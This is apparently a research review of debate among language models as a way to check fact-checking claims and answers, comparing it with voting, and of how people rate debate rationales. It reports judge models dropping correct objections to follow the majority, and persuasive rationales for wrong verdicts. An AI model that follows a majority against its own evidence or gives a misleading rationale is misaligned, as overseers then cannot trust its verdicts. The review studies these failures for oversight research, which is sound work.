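Debate is easier to test as an automatic checker than as a method of oversight. Researchers run the whole system on claims or answers that people have already labelled and count the correct verdicts. The count is hard to interpret because a debate system usually differs in several ways from the systems it is compared with. It makes more model calls, it may search for more evidence, and its developers may have trained it on more data. Any of these could raise accuracy even if the debate contributed nothing.

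### DebateCV with and without training

He et al. tested DebateCV on the 500 AVeriTeC claims they held out of training. Every row of the table uses Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, either as a lone fact-checker or as the judge of a debate. The retrieved evidence comes from HerO's automatic search.

| Role of Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy with human-collected evidence | Accuracy with retrieved evidence |
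|---|---|---|
| Lone checker, no fine-tuning | 76.8% | 62.4% |
| Lone checker, fine-tuned (HerO) | 80.4% | 70.2% |
| Debate judge, no fine-tuning | 66.6% | 53.8% |
| Debate judge, fine-tuned only on debates it had judged correctly | 76.4% | 63.0% |
| Debate judge, fully fine-tuned (DebateCV) | 83.4% | 72.8% |

DebateCV beat HerO by 3.0 and 2.6 percentage points, or 15 and 13 claims out of 500. With evidence from a different search system, it led by 5.8 points. All three differences are statistically significant. On a stricter score, which counts a correct verdict only if the search found evidence close to what the human annotators used, DebateCV scored 54.4% and HerO scored 52.6%.

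Without fine-tuning, debate made the judge less accurate than the same model working alone, by 10 points with human-collected evidence and almost 9 points with retrieved evidence. Up to 125 of its 231 errors with retrieved evidence may have come from answering "not enough evidence" too often. It also did worse in longer debates, getting 69% of claims right when it settled them after one round and 31% when they went to three. Claims that need three rounds are presumably harder, but the fine-tuned judge got 11 of its 19 three-round claims right.

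Most of DebateCV's accuracy therefore depends on training with human labels. Fine-tuning raised the lone checker's scores by 3.6 and 7.8 points, and the debate judge's by 16.8 and 19.0. Without the corrected examples (the fourth row of the table), the debate judge did only about as well as the lone checker did before fine-tuning.

The best available estimate of what debate itself adds is the difference between the two fine-tuned systems, roughly 3 to 6 points. Even that could be too high, because DebateCV uses at least three model calls to reach a verdict and HerO uses one. When He and colleagues took a vote among three copies of Llama-3.1-8B that weren't fine-tuned, it was 1.2 and 1.4 points more accurate than a single copy, but they did not test a vote among three fine-tuned copies. DebateCV's judge also learned from explanations written by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, and HerO didn't.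 A single checker fine-tuned on similar explanations would be a fairer comparison.

All the models in these tests date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so debate might help more or less with them than it did here. A stronger judge may need less training. With GPT-4o as an untrained judge, debate scored 65.4% on the retrieved evidence, slightly more than the 63.8% GPT-4o scored alone. But a stronger model checking alone may also overlook less, which would leave debate fewer mistakes to correct.

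### Better evidence or better arguments?

*Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes ED2D, a system with a more elaborate format. Two teams of four GPT-4o agents argue over whether a news claim is true or fake, in five stages from opening statements to judgment. Partway through, the system searches Wikipedia, sorts the passages into supporting, refuting and neutral, and gives them to the debaters. A panel of AI judges scores both teams on five criteria, such as factuality and quality of reasoning. The two teams' scores on each criterion must add up to seven, which rules out a tie.

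Han and colleagues tested it on two existing collections of real and fake news and on Snopes25, a new set of 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes reviewed in the first half of 2025. GPT-4o's training data ended earlier, so the model could not have memorised those reviews. They also gave the simpler methods evidence from a similar search, but don't say whether every method received the same passages.

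| Method (all with GPT-4o) | Weibo21 | FakeNewsDataset | Snopes25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, with evidence | 74.3% | 73.3% | 69.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, with evidence | 78.2% | 75.4% | 68.0% |
| Plain four-turn debate, with evidence | 78.5% | 77.2% | 70.7% |
| Five-stage debate, no evidence | 82.2% | 81.7% | 74.1% |
| ED2D (five-stage debate, with evidence) | 83.6% | 84.5% | 77.9% |

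A plain debate with evidence scored only 0.3 to 2.7 points higher than a single model reasoning step by step with evidence. The five-stage format did much better, even without a search, and adding the search raised its score by another 1.4 to 3.8 points. The format mattered more than the evidence, which is a little surprising for fact-checking. One possible reason is that the five-stage format uses more computation, with eight debaters and several judges. The baselines don't include a majority vote over a comparable number of single answers, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from the format and how much from the extra model calls.

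ED2D's judges, like the untrained DebateCV judge that tended to give neutral verdicts, had no training in judging, but their only options were "true" and "fake". He et al. object that this oversimplifies the task, since many real claims lack enough evidence either way. On Snopes25, ED2D accepted 49 of the 252 false claims and rejected 50 of the 196 true ones. These errors matter more because its developers want its explanations to change readers' minds.

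*Tool-MAD*, a system by Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), relies more on evidence. Two agents check a claim together and try to reach a consensus. One searches a store of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. After each round, each agent reads the other's answer and can rewrite its own search query. The debate ends if they agree and their answers are automatically scored as relevant and well supported by the documents. Otherwise it continues for up to three rounds, and then a judge decides.

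One debate concerned a claim about who owned the *Trinidad and Tobago Guardian*. The first query, about the newspaper's ownership history, returned only part of the answer. A later, more specific query about the relationship between two companies, Guardian Media Limited and ANSA McAL, returned documents that described the chain of ownership.

Using GPT-4o-mini, Tool-MAD averaged 71.0% over four fact-checking benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for an earlier debate system that gathered all its evidence before the debate began. This three-point lead is weak evidence, because each benchmark contributed only 200 claims and the margin of error on a single score is six or seven points either way. Giving the agents different tools had a clearer effect. On the FEVEROUS benchmark, they scored 60.5% when both used the Wikipedia store or both searched the web, and 71.5% when each used a different tool.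 On the other three benchmarks, mixing the tools gained 5.5 to 9 points over the better of the two same-tool setups.

Rewriting the queries added much less, 0 to 2.5 points. Most of Tool-MAD's advantage therefore seems to come from having two sources, and a single agent might get much of it by using both tools. Jeong and colleagues gave their single-agent baseline only the Wikipedia store, so they did not test this.

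### Accepting and rejecting mathematical answers

Debate produced a much larger gain on competition mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong and nobody has to search for evidence. In the *VeRA* experiment, five copies of GPT-5.2 examined each proposed answer. Each copy had a different task, such as checking the algebra, testing boundary cases or solving the problem independently. They debated for up to five rounds. The system accepted an answer only if at least three copies found positive support for it, and it did not count doubts alone as a refutation.

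Debate raised *precision*, the share of accepted answers that were right, from 55.1% with a single GPT-5.2 judge to 92.5%. It also raised the share of right answers that were accepted from 52% to 64%. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 88%, but the single judge was a weak baseline, since rejecting every answer would have been right 70% of the time.

A majority vote among five single judges might have achieved much of the improvement with five model calls per answer, compared with up to 25 for debate. The single judge accepted 18% of wrong answers and 52% of right ones. If five such judges made independent errors, and an answer needed three of their votes, they would accept about 6 of the 137 wrong answers and 31 of the 58 right ones, for a precision of about 84%. Copies of one model share many errors, so a real vote would probably do worse. The experiment tested neither such a vote nor a single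 judge with longer to reason, so the contribution of the arguing itself is unknown.

### Debate against a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why voting might account for most of the gains from multi-agent debate. Suppose three copies of a model answer a question, two of them correctly, and in each round every copy adopts the answer of one of the three at random. On average, the share of right answers stays at two thirds, so when all three eventually agree, they will be right two times out of three. A majority vote at the start would have been certain to be right. If only one copy had started with the right answer, the vote would have been wrong, while copying would have led the group to the right answer one time in three. Copying can help or hurt on a given question, but it raises the average share of right answers only if they are more persuasive than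 wrong ones.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, work out what that would take. Debate can beat a vote in two ways. It can recover a right answer that the majority had outvoted, or it can produce one that nobody had at the start. It can also lose by spoiling answers on which the vote was right. This gives the equation

gain over voting = H × R + N × I − V × L,

where H is the share of questions on which some agent is right but the vote is wrong, N is the share on which no agent is right, and V is the share on which the vote is right. R and I are the fractions of H and N that debate gets right, and L is the fraction of V that it spoils.

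In one of their tests, four slightly altered copies of the small model Qwen3-4B answered 300 questions from a range of academic subjects. The initial vote was right on 72.3% of them, and at least one copy was right on 84.0%, so H, the difference, was 11.7 points. After five rounds, the group was right on 76.3%, a gain of 4 points. But the share of questions on which at least one copy was right had fallen to the same 76.3%. No right answer was left in the minority, so neither another vote nor a judge choosing among the copies' answers could have improved the result.

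Zhao and colleagues also compared ordinary debate among four copies of a model with a vote over 20 independent answers, which they treat as an equal budget. With Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% and the vote 71.6%. With OLMo-3-7B, another small model, debate averaged 60.1% and the vote 58.2%. Most of debate's lead with Qwen came from 60 questions about morality, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without them, the lead falls from 3.2 points to 0.8. With OLMo, debate did worse than the vote on both mathematics benchmarks. These results are more favourable to debate than those in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, where it had no advantage over a vote of nine, but the benefit is still small and uneven.

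They do provide good evidence that arguments can carry information. They took reasoning for right and wrong answers from earlier debates, removed every mention of the answers, and matched the texts in length. On both benchmarks, both models they tried leaned more towards the right answer after reading the reasoning for it than after reading the reasoning for a wrong one. So these models weren't only copying the answers stated in the arguments, though the effect on final accuracy was modest.

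Voting looks even stronger when one agent has been misled. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave some agents a false passage about the question, but told none of them to deceive. An agent could easily be misled this way in fact-checking, for example by retrieving an outdated page. The study compared a debate among three agents with a vote over three independent answers, and showed the false passage to the same number of models in each.

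With one misled agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on questions of moral judgement it was 7 to 12 points worse with all three models tested. In a vote, two correct answers beat a wrong one, but in a debate the misled agent has a chance to win over the others. The misled agent did harm by disagreeing more often. It wasn't especially persuasive, since agents that disagreed with it were no more likely to adopt its answer than any other dissenter's.

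Debate did better when two or all three agents had read the false passage, recovering up to 24 points over the vote, although one of the three models benefited only on some tasks. Discussion can sometimes correct the answer when most agents are wrong, which a vote can't do. But a one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points for debates that ended in a vote, and it takes almost no extra compute. A developer could try the warning before running longer debates.

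### Unanimity after one round

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) measured how models that debate a claim reach a unanimous verdict, which looks like strong confirmation. Seven language models from seven companies judged whether computer programs were correct, and Shu determined the right answers by running each program on a full set of tests. The models first voted without seeing one another's verdicts. In each of three further rounds, every model saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and then voted again.

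The main analysis covers 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round. The judges were unanimous on 39.5% of them in the blind vote and on 95.2% after one round of debate. Two more rounds raised this to 99.3%. Meanwhile, the accuracy of the majority verdict rose from 91.8% to 92.4%, a gain of two programs. Of the verdict changes in the first round, 96.3% were towards the majority the judges had just seen.

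Many of those changes must have corrected an individual judge's mistake, since the majority was usually right. But some judges abandoned correct objections. One found a real bug in a program, then withdrew its verdict, explaining that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation." In the blind vote, the panel was wrong on 24 programs and unanimous on 8 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22 and unanimous on all of them.

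Shu then repeated the first round with parts of the debate removed to find out what had caused the convergence. The results below cover the 280 programs with usable verdicts in every version.

| What the judges saw before deciding again | Unanimous verdicts | Share of the full debate's increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (blind vote) | 43% | – |
| A request to take a second careful look | 84% | 80% |
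| Random verdicts with generic justifications | 78% | 69% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, no reasoning | 90% | 91.5% |
| Real verdicts and reasoning (full debate) | 94% | 100% |

Showing judges only each other's verdicts produced more than nine tenths of the increase in unanimity. Adding the reasoning raised unanimity by another 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1), and the longer prompt, rather than the arguments in it, could account for part of that. Four fifths of the increase occurred even when judges saw nothing from the other judges, so models that reconsider a program seem to settle on the same verdict by themselves. The displayed verdicts mainly affected the direction of the changes. When those verdicts were random, 89.5% of the changes still followed the majority shown.

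The loss of disagreement matters in practice because developers can use disagreement to decide which verdicts to check. Shu tried replacing one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. One vote can change a seven-judge verdict only when the judges are split four to three. Before the debate, the substitution corrected two wrong verdicts and made no correct ones wrong. It changed no verdicts after the first round of debate or any later round.

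The amount of information the debate destroyed is less clear than these results suggest. Of the panel's 176 initial split verdicts, 16 were wrong (9%), compared with 8 of the 115 unanimous ones (7%), so a split vote was a poor warning of error among these programs. Four-to-three splits were a better warning. Across all 600 programs in the blind vote, the panel was right on 65.3% of those splits and 85.5% of the other programs. The main analysis excluded most of these close cases because at least one judge, usually the same one, later gave an unreadable answer. The 291 remaining programs are therefore easier than average, and the experiment can't show how debate affects verdicts on many of the hardest programs.

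The pattern held without the judge responsible for most of the unreadable answers, with unanimity still rising from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. It also held outside programming. In a smaller test on 141 mathematics answers, unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2%, and the number of unanimous wrong verdicts rose from one to seven.

Agreement after a debate is therefore not independent confirmation. If seven judges were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, a unanimous verdict would be wrong about once in 16,000 cases. Shu's panel was wrong in 7% of its unanimous verdicts before the debate and almost 8% after it. Even the blind votes were far from independent, since different companies' models tend to misjudge the same programs. Unanimity was even less informative after the debate because the panel almost always reached it.

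Judges that share a model and its evidence are even less independent to begin with. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three copies of GPT-5.5, playing a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, decide whether a given text supported a claim. The advocate and the expert tended to be wrong on the same claims, with correlations between their errors of 0.67 to 0.93 across six benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical errors. Their second-round arguments mostly repeated points from the first. Verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 90% were right only about 58% of the time.

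The panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above a single judge to 4.4 points below it. These figures don't isolate the effect of debate, because the single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini. When Ji compared the panel with a stronger single judge on the benchmark that had shown the 8.5-point gain, the panel was 1.3 points less accurate. Where the panel helped, it mostly accepted more claims or rejected more claims than the single judge had, which raises accuracy only if the single judge was accepting too few or too many.

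Shu recommends running any outside check before the judges see one another's verdicts or reconsider their own. A fact-checking system could do this with little extra work by recording each model's blind verdict first and sending the cases with the closest votes to a person or another source of evidence. Ji suggests using different models as judges or giving them different evidence, which fits Tool-MAD's gain from using two search tools. A third or fourth round of discussion is unlikely to have the same effect, since almost all the convergence in Shu's experiment had happened by the end of the first round.

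## How people have been asked to rate debate rationales

Benchmark scores measure only whether verdicts are correct, so researchers usually ask people to rate the explanations. AI raters would be cheaper, but language models can't reliably assess whether an explanation is faithful, according to *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* (2024), an early attempt to improve fact-checkers' explanations through debate among models.

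What a rating study can establish depends on who the raters are, what they see, what they are asked, which answers they can give, how researchers pick the items, and how many people rate each one. For example, a rater who sees a rationale without the debate can judge whether the rationale is clear but not whether it reports the debate accurately.

### Two rating studies of DebateCV

He and colleagues recruited 36 people with at least postgraduate-level expertise in communications or journalism. The same people took part in two studies that otherwise had little in common.

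| Choice | Comparison with HerO | Check of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rationales? | HerO and DebateCV's trained Moderator | The Corrector, which knew the right verdict |
| What did raters see? | The claim, the retrieved evidence and both rationales in random order | The debate and the rationale |
| What did they rate? | Evidence used, sources of uncertainty, reasoning pathway | Quality of the debate, and how well the rationale reflects it |
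| Scale | 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) | "Not likely", "likely" or "very likely" |
| Items | 50 claims that both systems got right | 50 random samples from SynDeC |
| Raters per item | At least three | At least three |
| Reported agreement | None | Alpha of 0.83 for debates and 0.71 for rationales |

Only the check of the training data concerns faithfulness to the debate. For the rationales, raters were asked "To what extent does this justification accurately summarize and reflect the debate?", and 94.8% of the answers were "likely" or "very likely". For the debates, they were asked how far the debaters consistently defended their side with relevant evidence and good reasoning, and 96.2% of the answers were in those two categories. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale as kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), so values of 0.71 and 0.83 mean that the raters mostly gave similar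 answers.

With 50 rationales, each one accounts for two percentage points, so 94.8% must be a share of individual ratings. If each rationale had three ratings, about eight of the 150 were "not likely". Those eight could be spread over as few as three rationales or as many as eight.

The answer options also fit the question poorly, because "to what extent" asks for a degree and "likely" expresses a probability. Two of the three options are favourable, and the 94.8% combines them (51.1% and 43.7% of the ratings). Suppose a rationale reports most of a debate correctly but credits one side with an argument it never made. "Likely" is probably the closest option, so rationales could score highly and still contain a good number of small inaccuracies. He and colleagues conclude that the rationales convey the debate "without hallucinations", but they didn't ask raters to look for any in either question.

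### What the 94.8% leaves out

A rationale can reflect a debate accurately and still defend the wrong verdict. In the debate about Australian water rights, the correct label is "not enough evidence", but a rationale that accurately reported both sides' speculation and then concluded "refuted" would still deserve a "very likely" from the raters.

He and colleagues nevertheless cite this study in a footnote as showing that the rationales "align with human judgements on the verdict". But the raters never gave a verdict, and the rationales match the human verdict only because the Corrector had to justify it.

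The ratings also cover only the rationales in the training data, which GPT-4o wrote. When DebateCV is in use, the trained Moderator, a much smaller model, writes the rationales. A model trained on accurate summaries may well produce accurate summaries, but He and colleagues didn't ask anyone to compare the trained Moderator's rationales with its debates. Raters did see the Moderator's rationales in the comparison with HerO, but they had only the claim and the evidence to check them against, not the transcript.

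### Only right verdicts

In that comparison, DebateCV's rationales scored clearly higher on average than HerO's: 3.67 against 2.60 for evidence used, 3.07 against 2.22 for acknowledging uncertainty, and 3.59 against 2.49 for the path from evidence to conclusion. On evidence, raters scored DebateCV's rationale higher in 57.6% of cases and HerO's in 14.9%, with the rest tied.

These gaps are too large to dismiss, though the debate may not have caused all of them. The raters may have liked the fuller style the Moderator learned from GPT-4o's explanations. Random order also doesn't fully hide which system wrote each rationale, because the Moderator's rationales sometimes mention "the Affirmative" and "the Negative". On uncertainty, DebateCV's score is barely above the middle of the scale.

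The more serious limitation is that He and colleagues sampled only claims that both systems had got right. This was sensible for comparing the writing, since raters might otherwise have marked down whichever system reached the wrong verdict. But it excluded the 136 of 500 test claims that DebateCV got wrong with this evidence, so the study can't show whether raters would notice a good-looking rationale for a wrong verdict. Outside an experiment, this is what people most need to know, because they don't know in advance which verdicts are right.

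Readers may find a rationale sound even when its conclusion is wrong. In *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe G-Defense, a fact-checker that splits a claim into parts, writes one explanation for why each part is true and another for why it is false, and compares them. To test the idea behind it, they had GPT-4 score such competing explanations for whole claims. When GPT-3.5 explained why true claims were false, its explanations averaged 4.30 out of 5 for soundness. Llama 3.1's explanations averaged 3.57 when it did the same, and 4.33 when it explained why true claims were true. The correct side generally scored higher, which is what G-Defense relies on. But someone who reads only one explanation and rates it 4.30 has little reason to suspect that it is wrong.

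GPT-4's scores can't replace human ones. A study like He and colleagues' could test whether human ratings help spot errors by mixing in 25 rationales for wrong verdicts without telling the raters. If those averaged 3.5 and the others 3.7, the ratings would be almost useless for spotting errors, however closely the raters agreed.

### What fact-checkers want from a rationale

He and colleagues took their three criteria from *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), a study based on interviews with ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents. The interviewees wanted an explanation to trace the system's reasoning, point to specific evidence, and show uncertainty and gaps in the information. They also wanted it to be *replicable*, so that a reader could repeat the check. Replicability was the most prominent theme, and all ten discussed it, but DebateCV's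 raters had no scale for it.

One Polish fact-checker described publishing every step, down to which database to open and which page to search for. An automatic checker would have to list the sources it consulted, the search terms it used and its reasons for choosing one source over another. Raters could test replicability by following the steps and recording whether they reach the same passage. Researchers would learn more from this than from opinions about whether the evidence looks comprehensive. The test would be practical to add because DebateCV already prompts its debaters for web addresses.

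Several of the fact-checkers didn't know how to interpret a confidence score, and one asked what the difference was between 65 and 74. The Polish fact-checker would have welcomed a score of 70% if the tool had given a reason for its uncertainty, such as a key report coming from a scientist with several retracted papers. The same score without a reason would have made him more sceptical. Raters can reward such reasons on a five-point scale for "sources of uncertainty", but only if they know to look for them.

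The interviewees disagreed about whether an explanation must match how the system reached its verdict. Some would accept a simplified account that they could understand and show to readers. An American journalist worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Human fact-checkers' own articles don't fully record how they decided, either. Warren and colleagues point out that the research can be chaotic while the article presents a straight path through it. Readers can still check such an article by following its evidence. Replicability can therefore partly substitute for faithfulness to the decision, though checking the evidence won't show whether a system reached its verdict for some other reason.

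### Professionals rating whole articles

Professional fact-checkers were the raters in Sahnan, Corney and colleagues' *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025). The study introduced QRAFT, in which one model plans an article, a second writes it, and a third questions the writer and suggests edits. QRAFT isn't a debate system, because no model argues for an assigned side, but its evaluation fills some of the gaps in DebateCV's.

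For each of 12 claims about climate change, the fact-checkers rated four articles without knowing who had written them. One came from QRAFT, two from other AI systems, and one from the organisation that had originally checked the claim.

| Average score out of 5 | Human article | QRAFT | GPT-4o-mini alone | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the claim and verdict | 5.00 | 4.47 | 4.41 | 3.75 |
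| Comprehensibility | 4.66 | 4.16 | 3.91 | 3.50 |
| Explains why the claim matters | 3.25 | 3.75 | 2.83 | 3.41 |
| Presentation of evidence | 4.79 | 3.45 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| Publishability | 4.83 | 3.25 | 3.16 | 2.00 |

The human articles make the other scores easier to interpret. Without them, 3.45 for evidence might seem like a good score. DebateCV's 3.67 has no such reference point, even though AVeriTeC includes a human-written justification for every claim and He and colleagues could have included those among the justifications people rated.

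The questionnaire also described each score. For evidence, a 2 meant that the article mostly summarised its sources, a 4 that its arguments had some gaps in logic, and a 5 that it built accurate arguments from each source. Two raters who both choose 4 on this scale have probably noticed similar faults, whereas two who agree on a scale from "very poor" to "very good" may just be similarly generous.

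Prometheus 2, an AI judge designed for grading text, scored a larger set of articles and rated QRAFT above GPT-4o-mini on evidence, by 4.56 to 4.11, whereas the fact-checkers rated QRAFT slightly lower. With only 12 claims, that reversal could be chance, but the fact-checkers' comments suggest they were looking for something the AI judge missed. They said QRAFT presented relevant facts but made mistakes in using them to explain the verdict. It sometimes stated as a general fact something true only in a particular context, much as HerO used a 2008 figure to judge a statement about 2020. Professional fact-checkers are well placed to catch such mistakes because, as they told Sahnan and colleagues, they check an article's arguments against the evidence it cites.

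One question came close to testing whether the evidence supports the verdict: "Do the contents of the article support the proposed veracity assessment of the claim?" But a rater who didn't open the sources could give a 5 to an article that consistently misquoted them in favour of the verdict. All three AI systems had received the correct verdict before writing, so these fact-checkers, like DebateCV's raters, never had to detect a persuasive case for a wrong conclusion.

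The professional fact-checkers didn't share a single standard. Even the human articles scored only 3.25 for explaining why the claim was worth checking, because some organisations require such an explanation and others don't. Some fact-checkers preferred official documents as sources, while others accepted news reports. Sahnan and colleagues give no agreement figure. Some disagreement of this kind would be legitimate, and more training for the raters wouldn't remove it.

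### Agreement on rankings but not on scores

The human evaluation of G-Defense shows how far raters can diverge. Wang and colleagues asked five English-speaking adults to rate the explanations that G-Defense and several other systems produced for 30 randomly chosen claims. The raters used four five-point scales, which covered whether an explanation fitted the claim's true label (*misleadingness*), added background and context (*informativeness*), seemed valid and logical (*soundness*), and was well written and easy to follow (*readability*).

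| Scale | Alpha | Alpha after normalisation | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleadingness | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Informativeness | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Soundness | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Readability | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.64 |

On three of the four scales, the raters agreed little more than chance would predict. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to personal scoring habits. If one rater gives three systems 3, 4 and 5 and a stricter rater gives them 1, 2 and 3, their scores differ even though they rank the systems in the same order. Normalisation adjusts for such habits but raised alpha only to between 0.23 and 0.37, so most of the disagreement must have another source.

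Kendall's W measures how much raters agree on the order of the systems, rather than on their scores, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. By this measure, the raters agreed fairly well. Some of the ordering was probably easy, because one older system produced disconnected sentences copied from news reports, and another, the "oracle", was given the true label before it wrote. G-Defense ranked second, behind the oracle.

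These ratings therefore support the claim that G-Defense's explanations tend to be better than those of older competing systems, which is enough for a developer choosing between two fact-checkers. But a reader deciding whether to trust a single explanation needs to know how good that one is, and its rating doesn't establish this because another rater could easily have given it a different score.

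Misleadingness had the highest alpha, perhaps because it is the only one of the four qualities that raters can judge by something other than their own taste. DebateCV's raters may have agreed much more because their question was also narrow, and they could check the rationale against a transcript. But they also had three possible answers instead of five, and more relevant education, and the two studies differ too much to separate these causes.

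Raters agreed even more closely in another study with a narrow question. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) examined medical questions on which several AI agents had given the same answer. In one case, three agents all correctly recommended atropine for a slow heartbeat but gave three incompatible accounts of how the drug works. Three medically trained raters scored 50 pairs of explanations for how well the reasoning matched. Their scores for a pair never differed by more than one point, and their rankings of the pairs correlated at 0.93 to 0.99. This is strong evidence that the raters understood the question in the same way. But two explanations can match because both contain the same mistake, so a high score doesn't show that either is correct.

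### Matching the question to the property

Some studies of debate have people rate only the rhetoric. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), raters read two debates on the same topic and chose the more persuasive of two speakers who held the same position. Their instructions said that only the attention checks had correct answers. In *R-Debater*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 members of a university debating association score speeches on six ten-point scales, including emotional appeal and factual authenticity, and pick a favourite, which was the new system's speech 76% of the time. Both designs suit research on persuasion, but a preference for one speech over another doesn't validate a verdict.

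None of the questions in these studies tests whether a rationale is faithful to the decision. Raters can read what a judge model wrote, but they couldn't see what produced its decision even if the questions were better worded or the raters agreed more closely. The table lists what each question can validate.

| Question to raters | Study | What a good score can validate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
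| Does the rationale accurately summarise and reflect the debate? | He and colleagues | Faithfulness to the debate | Whether the verdict is right and the evidence supports it |
| How good are its evidence, its treatment of uncertainty and its reasoning? | He and colleagues | Clear presentation and, in part, support from the evidence | Faithfulness to the debate, and whether raters would notice a wrong verdict |
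| Do the contents support the proposed verdict? | Sahnan and colleagues | A fit between rationale and verdict | Whether the verdict is right |
| Does the article build accurate arguments from its sources? | Sahnan and colleagues | Support from the evidence, if raters open the sources | Whether the article omits sources that would change the verdict |
| Does the explanation fit the true label? | Wang and colleagues | A correct verdict, if raters know the label | Whether the reasons given are sound |
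| Do two explanations use the same reasoning? | Wang and Yang | Consistency between AI agents | Whether either explanation is correct |
| Which speaker is more persuasive? | *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* | Persuasiveness | Whether the verdict is right, the evidence supports it or the rationale is faithful |
| Can a reader repeat the check from the explanation? | Not a rating question in any of these studies; a demand of the fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed | Support from evidence that others can inspect | Whether the system reached its verdict in the same way |

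## How to measure agreement between raters, and how much is needed

Even a well-chosen question is of little use if the answer depends mainly on who is answering. Researchers check this by giving the same rationales to several people and comparing their ratings. The simplest measure is the share of rationales on which two raters agree. However, two raters who approve of nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they haven't read the rationales, which is why agreement coefficients correct for this.

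### Kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two raters:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each approved the same number of items but picked them at random. Kappa is the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

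Dₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the study, whichever items they belong to. For unordered categories, two ratings disagree by 0 if they match and by 1 if they don't. On a five-point scale, researchers can count 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than 4 and 5. Because alpha compares pairs of ratings, it works with any number of raters and when some ratings are missing.

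Suppose two raters each accept or reject 100 rationales and agree on 94 of them.

| | Each rater accepts 95 | Each rater accepts 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 92 | 47 |
| Only rater A accepts | 3 | 3 |
| Only rater B accepts | 3 | 3 |
| Both reject | 2 | 47 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |

When two raters agree on 94% of items and each accepts 95% of them, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.37. If each accepts half instead, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.94 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.88. After rounding, alpha is the same as kappa in both cases.

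Highly rated rationales cause this problem because chance alone accounts for nearly all the agreement. With 95 acceptances, raters can exceed chance agreement by at most 9.5 percentage points, and one more disagreement lowers kappa by about 0.11, compared with 0.02 with 50 acceptances. In an extreme case from *Demo* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), AI models rated whether a medical chatbot's answers recommended laboratory tests or a specialist. Two of the models agreed on 97.58% of the answers, but their kappa was 0.000 because nearly every rating was "no" and they didn't agree on the exceptions.

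Such a low kappa reflects a real weakness, not a quirk of the formula. In the 95-acceptance example, each rater rejects five rationales, but they agree on only two rejections. If the purpose is to find bad rationales, these raters are not much help. Researchers can show this by reporting agreement on acceptances (92 of 95, or 97%) separately from agreement on rejections (2 of 5, or 40%).

A fairly high alpha can hide the same weakness when there are more than two possible answers. With three ratings for each of DebateCV's 50 rationales and the published mix of answers, an alpha that treats the answers as unordered could reach the reported 0.71 even if no two raters ever gave the same rationale the lowest answer, "not likely". Most of the agreement could then be about whether to answer "likely" or "very likely".

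### Other coefficients, rankings and intervals

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, a coefficient that is less sensitive to lopsided ratings. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement on two-way ratings as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of acceptances. Gwet reasoned that raters guess only on hard items, and that lopsided ratings suggest few items are hard. With 95 acceptances, chance agreement falls to 9.5% and AC1 is 0.93. With 50 acceptances, AC1 is 0.88, the same as kappa.

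The same 100 pairs of ratings therefore give 0.37 or 0.93, depending on the coefficient. AC1 is a reasonable summary of how consistently people rate a typical rationale, but it does not show how rarely they agree on the bad ones. Publishing the four counts in the table would let readers calculate either coefficient.

Rank agreement, which was much higher than alpha for G-Defense's raters, helps in choosing between systems but doesn't show whether the best one is good enough. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI rater that consistently scores answers 0.3 points lower than people do. Its scores could correlate with theirs at 0.95 but have a kappa of only 0.45. Of the 54 AI raters they tested, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people's scores, but only 27 of those agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with each other.

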